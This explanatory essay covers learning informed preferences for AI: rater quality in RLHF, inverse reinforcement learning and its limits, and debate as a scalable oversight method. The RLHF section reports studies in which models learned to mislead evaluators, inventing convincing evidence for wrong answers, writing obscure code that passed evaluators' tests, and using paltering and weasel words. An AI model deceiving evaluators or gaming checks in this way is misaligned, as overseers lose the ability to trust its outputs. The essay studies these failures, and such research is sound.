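In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of problem arises with real evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

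For the reading task, the researchers tried two preference models: one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and a general one fitted to public votes on chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes. They evaluated outputs produced before and after RLHF for 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

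| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After RLHF, they defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. They also wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the code. One proposed remedy is debate, in which another AI system could expose the invented evidence.

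In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the size of the effect. They found that in the reading task, the preference models never saw the passage, and the assistant saw such a short extract during training that about 87% of questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments, with almost no way to reward correct ones.

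Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general preference model, but gave the full text to both the preference model and the assistant. They also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; guessing would give 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, it learned to do little better than guessing.

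The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings. In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team replies that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the passage imitated people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique is convincing about the size of the effect, since a competent developer would let the assistant read the passage it has to discuss. But the original experiment still shows what can happen when nobody in the training loop can check the facts, and the repeat shows how much access to the full text can change the results. Because the repeat gave that text to both the assistant and the preference model, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the preference model being better informed.

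*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Four ways to improve the signal

The table shows the results of applying four remedies to the half-informed pool, where B's advantage was 0.20. The AI judge is assumed to pick B in 99 of 100 comparisons.

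| Remedy | B's advantage | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only informed or expert raters | 1.39 | Enough qualified people | They may not resemble patients |
| Count informed raters three times | 0.73 | A test of knowledge | Mistakes shrink but remain |
| Model what each rater knew | 1.39 | A record of their knowledge | The groups may differ in other ways |
| Have an AI judge apply a principle | 4.60 | A written principle | Its author settles the trade-off |

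Choosing better raters is the simplest remedy. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing preference models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality judgements can still improve them, but people with the expertise to judge long answers are hard to hire.

Experts also disagree. *TripScore* (2025) recruited 203 travel experts to compare itineraries, with three judging each pair, and left out pairs without a majority. The researchers estimated that even a perfect scoring rule could match the experts' choices only about 84% of the time. They saved the experts' time by first having a program reject itineraries that broke basic rules. A medical version could automatically check the stated frequency of hearing loss and leave raters to judge how to present it.

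If the developer can't replace uninformed raters, it can give them less weight. A common method adds a reliability parameter, here called k, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(k × (r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

A higher k means the rater's choices follow the rewards more closely, and a k of zero means they choose at random. This parameter suits careless raters, but the uninformed raters prefer A 70% of the time. To fit that with B's advantage set at 1.39, their k would have to be about −0.61, as if they wanted the opposite of what informed people want. Yet the same people may be perfectly reliable on questions where the side effect is irrelevant. Liu and colleagues describe versions of the model in which reliability varies by topic, which fit this case better.

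The developer must also find out which annotators are reliable. *REALM* (2026) presents a method that learns each annotator's expertise without being given the right answers. The method ranked the annotators correctly in every test, but measured their expertise poorly when there were only two options, as there are in most preference data. In one such test, it scored a reliable annotator 0.28 when the true figure was 0.9.

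The method could also treat the wrong group as reliable. If 70% of raters are uninformed, B wins only 45% of comparisons, and a program that judges raters by their agreement with others could mark the informed minority as unreliable. Removing inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, would not help, since someone who has never heard of the side effect can choose A every time. A short factual quiz provides evidence of who is informed without relying on the majority.

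Besides using the quiz result to set a weight, the developer can add it to the preference model as an input. The model can then learn that B leads by 1.39 among people who passed and trails by 0.85 among people who failed. The developer then trains the assistant on the rewards for people who passed. This gives the model context that was previously hidden, and still lets uninformed raters contribute what they can judge, such as whether an answer is kind or clear.

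But people who pass a medical quiz may also be older or more cautious than people who fail. Briefing a random half of the raters would solve this, because who knew the facts would then depend only on chance. Existing datasets rarely allow such an analysis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes them as typically containing the question, the answers, the choice and often the time, none of which shows what the rater knew.

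The last remedy replaces most of the raters' judgements with written principles. Developers first gave such rules to human raters. Coyne recounts that in 2022 DeepMind asked raters whether answers broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI the same year, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback in which an AI judge follows written principles. In the treatment example, the principle might be "Prefer the answer that states any risk of permanent harm and how common it is." The judge can apply this principle to thousands of drugs, and anyone can read it and object to it more easily than to a preference model's score.

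A judge that is given a principle also needs the facts to apply it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) classifies automatic judges by the information they receive, and distinguishes a judge given a policy document from a scoring program given the correct outcome. An automatic judge with the principle about permanent harm still can't penalise A without the information that the treatment can damage hearing, so it needs the fact sheet as much as a human rater does.

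Even a well-informed judge that follows the principle will choose B almost every time. If it chooses B 99 times in 100, B's advantage is ln(99), or about 4.6, more than three times the advantage implied by informed raters' choices. This number measures how consistently the judge applies the principle and doesn't reflect the 20 in 100 informed people who would still prefer A. Principles are therefore safest where nearly all informed people agree, for example that an answer must not invent a frequency. Informed raters should decide whether an answer to a frightened patient should mention a rare harm in its first sentence.

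## Inferring preferences from behaviour that contains mistakes

Preference models learn from comparisons that people make at a developer's request. An AI system could also learn from what people do anyway, such as what they buy, eat and watch, which would supply far more evidence than any team of raters. But people aren't briefed before making these everyday choices, and they sometimes make mistakes. To learn informed preferences from this behaviour, a system has to distinguish the choices that express what someone wants from those that are errors.

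### Working backwards from choices

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores highly on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this, searching for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. IRL extends the idea of revealed preference to whole sequences of actions.

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a rule for how preferences lead to behaviour. The simplest rule is that people always choose the option they value most. In the Boltzmann model, people are more likely to choose options they value more, but they sometimes choose others. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(k × value), where k is the person's choice sensitivity. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with k as the reliability parameter. The model treats mistakes as random noise, so it can't represent a person who regularly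 prefers one option but picks another.

Suppose Maya picks dessert over fruit on 80 of 100 evenings. If her sensitivity is 1, dessert has an advantage of about 1.39, the same as answer B had when 80% of informed raters chose it. A system designed to please her should then serve dessert.

But suppose dessert gives her pleasure worth 3 now and bad sleep worth −4 later, while fruit is worth 0. When she chooses, she gives the bad sleep only 0.4 of its full weight, so dessert seems better than fruit by 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4, and she again picks it 80% of the time. At full weight, dessert is worth 3 − 4 = −1. If discounting the bad sleep this much is an error, her informed preference is for fruit, so the same 100 evenings of choices are consistent with opposite informed preferences.

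More evidence, such as what Maya orders in the morning, can help. At that point the pleasure and the bad night are both in the future, so both get a weight of 0.4. Dessert then feels 0.4 worse than skipping it, and she would order it only 40% of the time. Someone who just likes dessert would still order it 80% of the time. If Maya's rate drops to 40%, a liking for dessert can't be the whole explanation, but the drop doesn't show which choice is the mistake. She may be weak at dinner, or she may be too strict in the morning, when she can't smell what she is giving up.

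Another response is to let the person help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed CIRL, a game in which a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach. In one example, a human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she makes two paperclips, as she would working alone, the robot could conclude that she cares mainly about paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot can learn that she values them almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the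 assumption that the human acts rationally. The robot still needs a model of how her actions relate to what she wants, though, and the game assumes that she knows what she wants, which is doubtful in Maya's case.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that the problem extends far beyond present bias. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce exactly the same behaviour. The table applies the paper's three main examples to Maya's evenings and adds the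 present-biased explanation.

| Explanation | How Maya chooses | Dessert's advantage | What to serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with noise | Usually picks what she prefers | 1.39 | Dessert |
| Anti-rational | Usually picks what she doesn't prefer | −1.39 | Fruit |
| Fixed policy | Picks dessert 80% of the time, whatever she wants | 0 | Either |
| Present-biased | Gives later costs a weight of 0.4 | −1 | Fruit |

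Seeing what Maya orders in the morning would not rule out any of the first three explanations. She could want dessert more in the evening under the rational explanation and less in the evening under the anti-rational one, and the fixed policy could have a different rate of ordering dessert for each time of day. If she says she regrets the dessert, that would not rule them out either, because each planner can produce the remark as another action.

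The ambiguity here reverses a person's ranking of the options, unlike harmless ambiguities in IRL such as doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. It would be natural to dismiss the anti-rational Maya as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, using the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation as their measure of simplicity:

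1. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour.
2. The fixed policy is just that program with a reward of zero. The rational explanation adds a few lines, which give a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and tell the planner to seek it. The anti-rational explanation adds two minus signs.
3. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
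4. A reasonable explanation, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, also has to say how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for things, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. All this detail makes the program longer.
5. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a reasonable explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

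Every step except the fourth, which is a conjecture, is proved for any sensible programming language. (The language has to be sensible because someone could design one in which the right answer takes a single character.) In the conjecture's favour, people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals sometimes change their minds about which choice in an experiment was rational. Even without the conjecture, the fifth step is damaging enough, because simplicity can't distinguish what Maya wants from its exact opposite.

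More data and faster computers won't remove the difficulty. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an "easy" version of goal inference, in which a system has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. Such a system could learn to predict Maya perfectly, including that she picks dessert. But to serve her better than she serves herself, it has to find a better policy than the one it learned from her, and Christiano identifies this as the difficult part.

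People can still infer something about Maya's preferences. Her friends would dismiss the idea that she is anti-rational, and they would probably agree about whether she has a problem with dessert. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and an AI system needs some too. Developers have tried to supply them in several ways.

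| Approach | Evidence it adds | Normative assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignorance and bias | Psychological findings about common errors | The errors on the developer's list really are errors |
| Synthesise partial preferences | The comparisons people make in their own thinking | Those comparisons are what people's preferences consist of |
| Use language models | How people write about wants and regrets | What people commonly call a mistake is one |

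### Modelling ignorance and bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) extends the Boltzmann model to include specific errors. Its program compares many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how much they discount the future and whether they foresee their own temptations. It calculates how probable each one is, given the observed actions.

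In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A committed doughnut lover would have gone to a nearer branch, so her route is hard to explain if she plans well, but it makes sense if she prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation. Beth, who has similar tastes and knows her weakness, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Beliefs also matter. Someone who walks towards a closed noodle shop and ends up at the café may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

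The researchers then gave the program three episodes in which someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without present bias inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The program, which allowed for present bias, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the person seemed to go out of their way to avoid temptation on one occasion. This was close to the judgement of 50 people who saw the same episodes, but they were almost evenly divided, with 54% thinking the person preferred the café and a margin of error of 7 points.

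Treating a false belief about a closed shop as an error is hardly controversial, and the definition of informed preference requires it. Evans and colleagues' treatment of time is more debatable. They take a person's real preferences to be the undiscounted ones, so a wish to enjoy things sooner counts as a bias by definition.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits at the step after that have a reward of 30. The person divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. It is unclear whether the best policy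 for this person includes exercising, because their earlier and later selves disagree. Skalse and Abate also prove that when people discount in this way, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the right policy.

A developer who models the right kind of bias must also estimate its size. Suppose the developer knows that Maya's pleasure is 3 and that dessert feels better by 1.4. The system can then infer the later harm only by assuming how heavily she weights it.

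| Assumed weight on later costs | Inferred cost | Full value of dessert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

A modest error in the assumed weight reverses the recommendation. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the standard models can be highly sensitive to such errors, including small errors in the discount rate. They also cite experiments in which more accurate models of human bias reduced the errors in the inferred rewards, so these models are worth improving even if none will ever be exact.

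Preferences are easier to learn from some decisions than from others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who choose between two options without knowing the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate on a possible tumour. An observer tries to learn how the doctor weighs unnecessary operations against missed tumours. The paper proves that the observer can sometimes identify this trade-off exactly, even if the doctor doesn't decide optimally, and that greater uncertainty makes it easier. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the setting restricts both what the doctor can care about and what kinds of mistakes the doctor can make.

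### Building preferences from partial ones

Two people can behave identically for opposite reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the odds, that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his cards are better. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice's reasoning differs between them, so an observer who could read her reasoning could tell which goal she had.

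Armstrong later turned this idea into a research programme for synthesising a person's preferences from partial ones. A partial preference is a comparison that someone makes in their own thinking between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and not poor. The programme has four main steps:

1. Identify the person's partial preferences and how strongly they hold each one. Brief hypothetical questions can bring out preferences the person hasn't thought about, but long or unusual ones might create new preferences.
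2. Group similar partial preferences and generalise them to new situations.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up, so that stronger preferences count for more.
4. Adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

For Maya, "this tastes better than fruit" might have a weight of 3 and "I'd rather sleep well" a weight of 4, so dessert is worth 3 − 4 = −1. If she also wants to worry less about her health, the fourth step might halve the weight on sleeping well, and dessert would then be worth 3 − 2 = 1.

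The programme handles factual errors well. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the synthesis keeps his wishes for happiness and respect and drops the plan. The synthesis does not improve anyone's character, so a selfish person's synthesised preferences remain selfish. Synthesised preferences resemble informed preferences in both respects.

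Examining people's thoughts directly avoids the impossibility result, which concerns behaviour. But this works only if the comparisons people make in thought count as their preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that this is a choice, and someone else might give more weight to habits or reflexes. The approach also requires finding these comparisons in the brain and working out what they refer to, which neuroscience can't yet do. A developer would therefore have to rely on what people say about their thoughts, and would face the problems with stated preferences.

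### Using what language models know about mistakes

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about temptation, regret and bad decisions. Hardly anyone describes people as anti-rational, so a system can use what these models have learned to rule out the anti-rational Maya without a hand-written list of biases.

Recent methods use language models to supply the probabilities that IRL needs. *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model propose what a person might believe or want, then estimate how likely the person's actions would be given each mental state. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) presents GOOD, a method that keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language and updates their probabilities during a conversation. According to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), GOOD has a language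 model play the user under each possible goal and checks how likely that simulated user would be to say what the real one said. GOOD also adds new goals and discards unlikely ones.

Suppose a system starts with a 50% probability that Maya is a contented dessert lover and a 50% probability that she wants to cut down. Either kind of person would pick dessert 80% of the time, so her picking it doesn't change these probabilities. But she also says, "I'll regret this." If the language model estimates that 5% of contented dessert lovers and 30% of people who want to cut down would say this, the probability that she wants to cut down rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%.

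The 5% and the 30% contain the normative assumption. Many people joke about regretting dessert because their culture treats sweet food as a small sin. If the language model takes such remarks too literally, it will mistake politeness for regret. It may also miss errors that people rarely notice in themselves, although its training data will include psychologists' descriptions of some of them.

Language models may also be poor at imitating fallible people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, without specific instructions, models that reason before answering consistently chose the option with the highest expected gain. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a task where they chose their own goals. People explored gradually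 and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. These models are about a year old, and recognising human mistakes is a different skill from imitating them. But GOOD depends on role-play, so a model that plays every user as a careful maximiser would give it the wrong probabilities.

Language models can also serve as test subjects, because researchers can assign them preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 24 profiles with different priorities, such as their own payoff or the environment, and had them play three games in which these priorities conflict. The researchers then estimated the models' preferences together with their errors, including discounting, short-sighted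 planning and occasional random choices. This predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and the inferred preferences broadly matched the assigned ones, with some differences between games and models. These results are encouraging, but good predictions alone would not show that the method had separated preferences from errors correctly. The assigned profiles provide a further check, which is not available for a person like Maya.

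### Whether there are actual preferences to check against

A more radical objection is that it is a mistake to search for Maya's real preferences. According to the essay *Goodhart*, even knowing the exact state of someone's brain leaves room for different inferences about what they want. Several accounts of the same person can be acceptable, and they need not be competing guesses at one true answer. On this view, once a developer has chosen a model of the human and a way to infer preferences from it, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against.

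This affects what a system should do when its models conflict. If it gives equal weight to the rational Maya (1.39) and the present-biased one (−1), dessert has an average value of about 0.2, so it serves dessert. With weights of 40% and 60%, the average is slightly negative, so it serves fruit. The weights can express how likely each model is to be true if one of them is, but if both are acceptable descriptions, the weights are another choice the developer makes.

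Armstrong largely accepts the objection. He aims to construct an adequate set of preferences rather than discover an existing one. He argues that even a rough construction should avoid disasters, because people's partial preferences include strong and general ones. For example, a system that prevented all painful relationships by keeping everyone alone would violate preferences that nearly everyone has. His argument is plausible for catastrophes that people can recognise, but it doesn't help with the dessert case, where either answer would be tolerable.

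Another answer is to model people as they want to be modelled. A smoker may want others to treat their craving as an addiction and not a preference, and a system could respect that. But the system would first need to infer this wish, which raises the same circularity as letting people choose their own idealisation procedure.

The objection has less force against informed preferences than against "true values" in general, because a developer who has specified which facts Maya should know, and when she should choose, can sometimes create those conditions. For example, Maya could keep a sleep diary for a month, then order her desserts a week ahead. If the present-bias model is right and she orders dessert 40% of the time, the chance that she would choose it on six or more of the seven evenings is only about 2%. If she did, the developer would have good reason to think that the model was wrong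 about what she wants when informed. This test is possible because Maya eats dinner every night, but it wouldn't work for Ruth, who will decide about her treatment only once.

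## How debate between AI systems is meant to inform a judge

Ruth can't try both options to find out which she wants, so she has to rely on what others tell her. A fact sheet helps, but it contains only what its authors know. An AI system that had read every trial report and a million patient records might find a pattern no doctor has noticed, such as which patients lose their hearing. Nobody could put that in a briefing, and a briefed rater wouldn't notice if an answer left it out.

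Ruth could ask the AI system directly. Researchers call this consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and a less knowledgeable judge questions it. But an adviser that has learned to win approval may do so by misleading her. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors human judges make in consultancies arise because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence. Ruth can't ask about a table in a trial report if she doesn't know it exists. Debate adds a second AI system that can point to the table and gains by doing so.

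### The protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true thing.
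5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

One model can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. After training, the developer can skip the argument and use the answer from step 2. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a preference model can learn to predict their verdicts. Debate can complement preference models by giving them better-informed judgements to learn from.

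Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose which answer to defend, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. The zero-sum reward is meant to stop them from cooperating. If both could win together, they might agree on a falsehood that the judge finds plausible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each statement and still be wrong, so the debate should continue until neither debater thinks it can change her mind again. If the first debater abandons Alaska and proposes Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

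The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep its story consistent with everything the opponent might reveal, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, but if it is false, the same training produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

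### How a limited judge could settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. One of their examples is counting prime numbers, and the same method works for patient records.

Suppose a database holds 1,048,576 patient records, and a judge who can't read them all needs to know how many of the patients lost their hearing. The first debater says 20,971, and the second says this is false. The first must then give a separate total for each half of the database, and the two must add up to 20,971. If the original total is false, at least one of the new totals must be false too, and the second debater points to it. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single patient, and the judge opens that patient's file.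 If the original total was true and the first debater keeps telling the truth, the file will confirm what the first debater said about that patient, whichever halves the second debater chose.

The judge has reached a verdict about the whole database by checking 20 additions and reading one record. She didn't have to find the error herself because the second debater had a strong incentive to find it.

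In the analogy, the questions a judge can answer without help correspond to the class P, the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. With a single adviser, she can also answer questions for which one piece of evidence is enough, such as whether any patient under 20 lost their hearing. These correspond to the class NP. No single record can show that a total is correct, but each further round of challenge and reply extends the range of questions she can answer. If longer questions can have proportionately longer debates, that range includes the whole class PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

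Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge needs to read. In their protocol, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single faulty step. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits (yes-or-no answers) to identify that step and 3 more to check it. For a billion steps, the judge would read about 33 bits in total.

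These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check. They also count the bits the judge reads, not how often she must exercise judgement. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would affect the total. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts the questions that a protocol puts to human judgement, and aims to keep that number small. But a debate about Ruth's treatment might be hard to judge even if it needed only one such question.

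### The treatment question in a debate

Suppose a frightened patient asks about the treatment, and the debaters argue over which answer the assistant should give. The first defends answer A, which is reassuring, and the second defends answer B, which mentions the hearing loss.

The first debater says that only patients with kidney disease lose their hearing, and this patient's kidneys are healthy, so a warning would frighten her for nothing. The fact sheet doesn't mention kidneys, so a briefed rater couldn't tell whether this is true. The second debater points to a table in the trial report showing that 14 of 700 patients with healthy kidneys lost their hearing. The judge looks up the table, sees that the risk is still 2 in 100, and declares the second debater the winner.

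After losing this way enough times, the first debater should learn to stop disputing the risk. It can still defend answer A by saying that 98 in 100 patients keep their hearing, that this patient is already frightened, and that she seems to want comfort. The second debater replies that the loss is permanent and that the patient can't weigh a risk she has never heard of. All of these statements are true, and the judge can't look up whether the risk or the comfort matters more, so she has to weigh them herself.

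Debate can settle the dispute about kidneys. It can also help judges weigh the considerations with better information, because each side has a reason to mention whatever the other leaves out, but it can't determine how much each consideration should matter. If judges resemble the informed raters from earlier, 80 in 100 will side with answer B. Both debaters will then learn to open with B, so debate can override the minority just as RLHF does.

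*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar problem for most methods that split hard tasks into easier ones. These methods rely on one person being able to judge each piece clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about some pieces. Splitting the task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. In the treatment case, the medical piece becomes much easier to judge, but the weighing stays about as hard.

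The debaters could give a third answer, that the choice depends on the patient and the assistant should ask how much she wants to know. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting that a question has no confident answer, provided it can defend the admission. In the holiday example, a debater could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Its opponent would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Asking the patient may well be the best answer, since it lets the person whose hearing is at risk weigh the options.

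Developers can also check whether a debate is working by asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If her opinion is still changing a lot at the end, the debate has not worked. For example, if she says that hearing loss is 6 times as bad as relief is good, then 15 times after the next statement, then 8 times after the one that follows, her final figure depends largely on who spoke last.

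### Judgements after reflection

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell proposed that AI systems should match the judgements people would make after reflecting, with relevant information and good arguments in front of them. They did not take people's immediate answers as the standard, because people lack knowledge, reason badly and have biases they would disown. Debate is meant to be a short cut to the reflective judgements. If the debaters can predict which considerations would change the judge's mind, each has a reason to raise the ones that help its case, and the judge may reach in minutes a view that would otherwise have taken her weeks.

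On this account, debate is a method for eliciting informed preferences, where being informed means having heard the best case on each side. This is one of several idealisation procedures. One debater could urge Ruth to try the headphones and the other could urge her to wait a month, but the judge would still have to decide which advice was better.

Irving and Askell also argued that the success of debate depends on facts about people. Machine learning research can show whether a system has learned to win debates, but not whether human judges reward honesty. They therefore proposed experiments in which people play all the roles, with experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. Researchers could run these before AI systems could argue well.

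One danger is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems right. If the judge already believes that modern medicines can't cause deafness, the first debater can build on this, and the second may run out of statements before changing her mind. Irving and colleagues think that above some standard of judging, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they don't know whether people meet that standard. In case people don't, Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, giving better judges more weight, or identifying the topics on which nobody judges well. This is still a concern, since most judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sided with a debater whose arguments contained a deliberate bias.

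### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the patient records example, the second debater could identify which half of the database had the false total. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where the debater can't locate the error.

They give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its divisors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible divisors into several ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a divisor. The opponent knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but identifying which one requires finding a divisor. This is so difficult that RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on that difficulty. The opponent can't point to the flaw, so it loses.

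This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also appeared in earlier practical tests of debate. In the treatment case, a debater might defend a false risk figure with a statistical reanalysis in hundreds of steps. Its opponent could be sure from other evidence that the result was wrong but still be unable to find the faulty step.

An earlier solution, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), requires a debater to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater can then win without far more computing power than its opponent. But the debaters can no longer examine only the disputed part, and a full argument may be enormously long.

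Prover–estimator debate keeps that advantage by giving the two systems different jobs.

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true. It doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. The prover picks a claim to examine further and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person can judge what is left.
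5. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong. The amount depends on the size of the error.

Suppose the prover makes five claims, one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each an 80% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and says that 80% is too low. It gains 0.2 if the claim is true, which happens four times in five, and loses 0.8 if the claim is false. On average it gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps it. But if all five claims are true and the prover knows this, it gains 0.2 every time, and the estimator has a reason to raise its estimates.

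Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can withstand any dishonest prover in this way, using computation comparable to the prover's. But their upper limit on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few claims at a time.

The method also rejects some true arguments. An estimator can defeat a delicate argument by being slightly doubtful about many of its parts. The prover can therefore be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change a little. (An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

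Suppose the claim is that most trials found that a treatment works, and 8 of 12 did. At least two of those eight results would have to be wrong to undo the majority. If each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of failing, even if the errors tend to occur together. At the same error rate, an argument with ten steps, all of which must hold, could have up to a 50% chance of failing. When every argument the prover can find for a true conclusion is fragile, the protocol rejects the conclusion. Rejecting it is sensible because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones, but an answer that loses a debate may still be correct.

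### Judges who make the same mistakes

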